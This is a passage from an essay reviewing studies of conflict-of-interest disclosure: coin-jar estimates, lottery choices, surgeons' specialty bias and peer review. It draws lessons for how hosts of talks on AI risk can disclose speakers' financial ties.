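Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019. Advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure, but Sah found little or no support for separate effects on listeners' estimates, accuracy or discounting. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records the result as "successful", which is true of the finding about advisers. When Sah combined the two studies, though, listeners earned less with disclosure.

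Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, tested only listeners, using an online version of the coin jars. The participants saw photographs, and Robertson supplied advice based on the average suggestions in the original study. Errors in this table are measured against unconflicted advisers' private estimates:

| Advice | What the listener learned about the adviser's pay | Average error |
|---|---|---|
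| None | Nothing | $9.76 |
| Biased | Nothing | $4.85 |
| More biased, as in the original study | It depended on a high guess | $6.49 |
| Unbiased | Nothing | $4.71 |
| Unbiased | It depended on a high guess | $4.77 |
| Unbiased | It depended on an accurate guess | $3.56 |

As in the original experiment, listeners who received biased advice did worse when the conflict of interest was disclosed. But Robertson had given those listeners worse advice than the listeners who got no disclosure, so the result does not show that disclosure alone hurt them.

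The results for unbiased advice are more useful here. Robertson stresses that listeners warned of a conflict were less accurate than those told that the adviser's interests matched their own. But listeners told nothing about the adviser's pay did about as badly as those who were warned. Listeners seem to have been suspicious already, and hearing that the adviser had no conflict helped. Hosts therefore have a reason to announce that a speaker has no relevant ties, as accredited medical courses must.

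Biased advice was also much better than none, because advisers knew far more about the jars than listeners did. Robertson expects disclosure to do more good where experts know little more than their audience, since listeners then lose less by ignoring them. AI talks often contain both kinds of material. A company researcher may know far more than the audience about how engineers train a model, but only a little more about what AI will do to society in 2040. It would be sensible for the audience to be more suspicious of the forecast.

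### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to follow advice, even though they trust it less. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired advisers with strangers who chose between two lotteries. One lottery had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. Some advisers could win a prize only if the other person chose the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended it, 81% of choosers complied if the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 53% if they did not know about it.

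The choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable rejecting it, because they did not want to deprive the adviser of a prize. The researchers compare this to giving money to a beggar. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) identifies another source of discomfort, the worry that refusing might imply that the adviser is corrupt.

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review of this research, describes a similar result from a ferry. A man offered more than 250 passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average for completing a survey. When he recommended the ticket, 20% took it, compared with 42% when he also said he would get a bonus if they did.

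This pressure falls sharply when somebody else discloses the conflict or the adviser leaves the room. In one of the lottery experiments, 84% of choosers followed the advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when a third party did. In another, the share fell from 88% to 50% when choosers could reconsider after the adviser had left.

People who attend a lecture can go home and disbelieve it, so most will feel little of this pressure. They could feel more of it if the speaker asks for a show of hands, a signature or a donation before they leave.

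### When a tie sounds like a qualification

A disclosed tie can also make an adviser seem more expert. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) studied men newly diagnosed with prostate cancer who could choose surgery or radiation. Some surgeons volunteered that they were biased towards surgery. According to Sah's review, 71% of these surgeons' patients chose surgery, compared with 26% of other surgeons' patients.

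The surgeons who mentioned their bias may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also ran a randomised experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon. Among the men who heard the surgeon disclose a bias, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The effect was much smaller than among the real patients. The men who heard the disclosure also trusted the surgeon's expertise more.

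Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, showed young adults a blog post that praised a flat-hunting website. Readers found the post more persuasive when it said that the website had paid the blogger. Fewer than half could recall the disclosure afterwards. Asking readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure made the post less persuasive, but often still at least as persuasive as it was without a disclosure.

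The same could easily happen in a talk on AI risk. A seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board is both a conflict of interest and an impressive credential, and at least one news site treated Paul Christiano's position as a reason to listen to him. An introduction that lists the seat among a speaker's achievements will probably add to the speaker's authority without making anyone think about the conflict. The chair could avoid this by explaining that the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

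### When disclosure makes advisers more careful

Sah and Loewenstein found that a duty to disclose deterred advisers from accepting conflicts of interest they could avoid, because they preferred to have nothing to declare (reported in Medical Xpress, 2014). Sah adds in her review that advisers need to know about the duty before they accept the conflict.

A lecture host usually asks about conflicts of interest too late for the speaker to avoid them. A professor invited to speak in November can't undo a grant that began in March, though she could still decline a sponsor's offer to pay for the trip. Universities and learned societies are better placed to discourage conflicts, because their rules apply when the professor is deciding whether to take the money.

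Disclosure may also improve the advice itself. In an interview with the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Sah said that when they had to disclose their conflicts, practising doctors and financial advisers gave better advice, but participants who only played advisers often gave worse advice. Sah's explanation is that disclosure reminds people of the norms of their role. They become more careful if the norm is to put the client first, but exaggerate if it is to look after themselves.

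This is encouraging for talks by scientists who see accuracy as part of their job. The effect of disclosure is less clear for a campaigner or a company's head of communications, whose colleagues may expect them to persuade.

Evidence from disclosure laws is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a paper on how disclosure can backfire, cites research in which a Massachusetts law on payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. The later federal law, which created the Open Payments register, had little effect on the average payment and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. If AI companies responded the same way, a register might mean fewer speakers with conflicts of interest, but those speakers would have larger financial ties.

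### How people treat researchers and doctors who declare industry money

Studies of real declarations have mostly found small effects or none. Robertson cites an experiment by Gabriel Silverman and colleagues in which doctors read summaries of research on a new drug. Declared conflicts had no significant effect on how likely the doctors were to prescribe it.

John et al. (2019), in *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a randomised trial at a medical journal with 885 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Only some reviewers saw the authors' full declarations before judging a paper, and seeing them had no detectable effect on their quality ratings. This is discouraging for disclosure at talks, because peer reviewers have more expertise than a lecture audience and a duty to look for flaws. However, many of the papers may have deserved the same rating anyway,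 since a conflict of interest doesn't make a study bad.

Patients reacted little to learning about their doctors' ties to industry. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and Robertson, 2021) reports a study of 1,903 patients at an American hospital. Before their appointments, some received a letter disclosing their doctor's industry ties worth $20,000 or more. According to Sah's review, 57% of patients knew about the ties afterwards, so many had read and understood the letter. But it did not significantly change their trust in the doctor or the hospital, or how many missed their appointments. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

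The kind of tie can matter. In a study by Kevin Weinfurt and colleagues, also cited by Robertson, people were less willing to join a hypothetical clinical trial if the researchers owned shares in a company with an interest in the result. A payment to the researchers for each participant did not deter them in the same way. People can also be too suspicious. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) uses the term "disclosure penalty" for the trust an adviser loses even when the advice is good.

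None of these studies involved AI, so they can't show whether funding from an AI company and funding from a safety philanthropy would reduce an audience's trust in a speaker equally. To test this cheaply, a university could show the same ten-minute recorded talk to several randomly chosen groups, give each group a different account of the speaker's funding (an AI company, a philanthropy worried about AI, or neither), and ask how far they believed the main claims. Ideally it would test both a reassuring talk and an alarming one, because people may overlook a speaker's funding when they like the conclusion.

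### How far the results apply to a lecture

Disclosure could work better or worse in a lecture than in these experiments. Lecturers rarely earn more for each person they convince, so they have less reason to exaggerate than the coin-jar advisers did. They also speak under their own names, often on a recording that critics can check. I expect moral licensing to be weaker in a prepared lecture than in a private conversation, but nobody has measured it in lectures.

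Lecture audiences are probably worse at correcting for a speaker's bias than the students in the experiments were. The students corrected too little even though they could earn money by correcting, and a lecture audience loses nothing immediately by believing an exaggeration. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which people learned how to react to disclosures through many rounds of feedback, and other research in which the power to punish biased advisers helped. An audience that hears a single forecast about the 2030s gets no feedback for years and can't punish the speaker.

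Some researchers think such real-world features make disclosure effective. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments favourable to disclosure are often the unrealistic ones, because they make it far too clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. Speakers on AI risk mostly believe what they say, so their audiences would not get such a clear signal.

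### Timing, wording and a second speaker

Robertson's experiment offers modest support for disclosing ties before a talk rather than after it. Listeners' average error on the first jar was $4.57 when the warning came before the advice and $5.63 when it came after. The benefit disappeared over all six jars, probably because listeners already knew about the conflict by the second one. A lecture resembles the first jar, since most people hear the speaker once. But even the early warning did no better than no warning, which gave an average error of $4.28 on the first jar.

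The evidence that more specific wording helps listeners is weak. Robertson told some listeners that advisers paid in this way suggested $7.68 too much on average. A few subtracted that amount, but others ignored the advice completely, and the group's average error did not improve. The share who did as well as a typical listener with an unbiased adviser rose from 11% to 21%, though this result was only marginally significant. Nobody could calculate such a figure for a talk on AI risk. A host can still name the company and say whether the tie is a salary, shares or a grant, which is relevant because Weinfurt's participants reacted differently to different ties.

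None of these experiments compared spoken with written disclosure. The case for speaking is practical, because conference audiences often can't read a disclosure slide before it disappears. The lottery experiments suggest that the chair should give the disclosure, because people feel less pressure when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict. Sah's review also recommends using a third party, along with clear wording and time to think.

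The best-supported addition to disclosure is a second expert who has no conflict of interest. In an experiment by Cain and colleagues, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. Robertson likewise found that disclosure helped listeners when unbiased advisers were also available.

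According to Loewenstein and colleagues, even this worked only when listeners received both pieces of advice at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. A host can meet the first condition by putting a respondent on the same stage instead of inviting a critic to lecture the following month. Finding a respondent without ties is harder in AI. A host could instead pair two speakers with opposite interests, but these experiments did not test that. The host should still arrange the second speaker, because Robertson's participants were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, and few people will go looking for it after a persuasive lecture.
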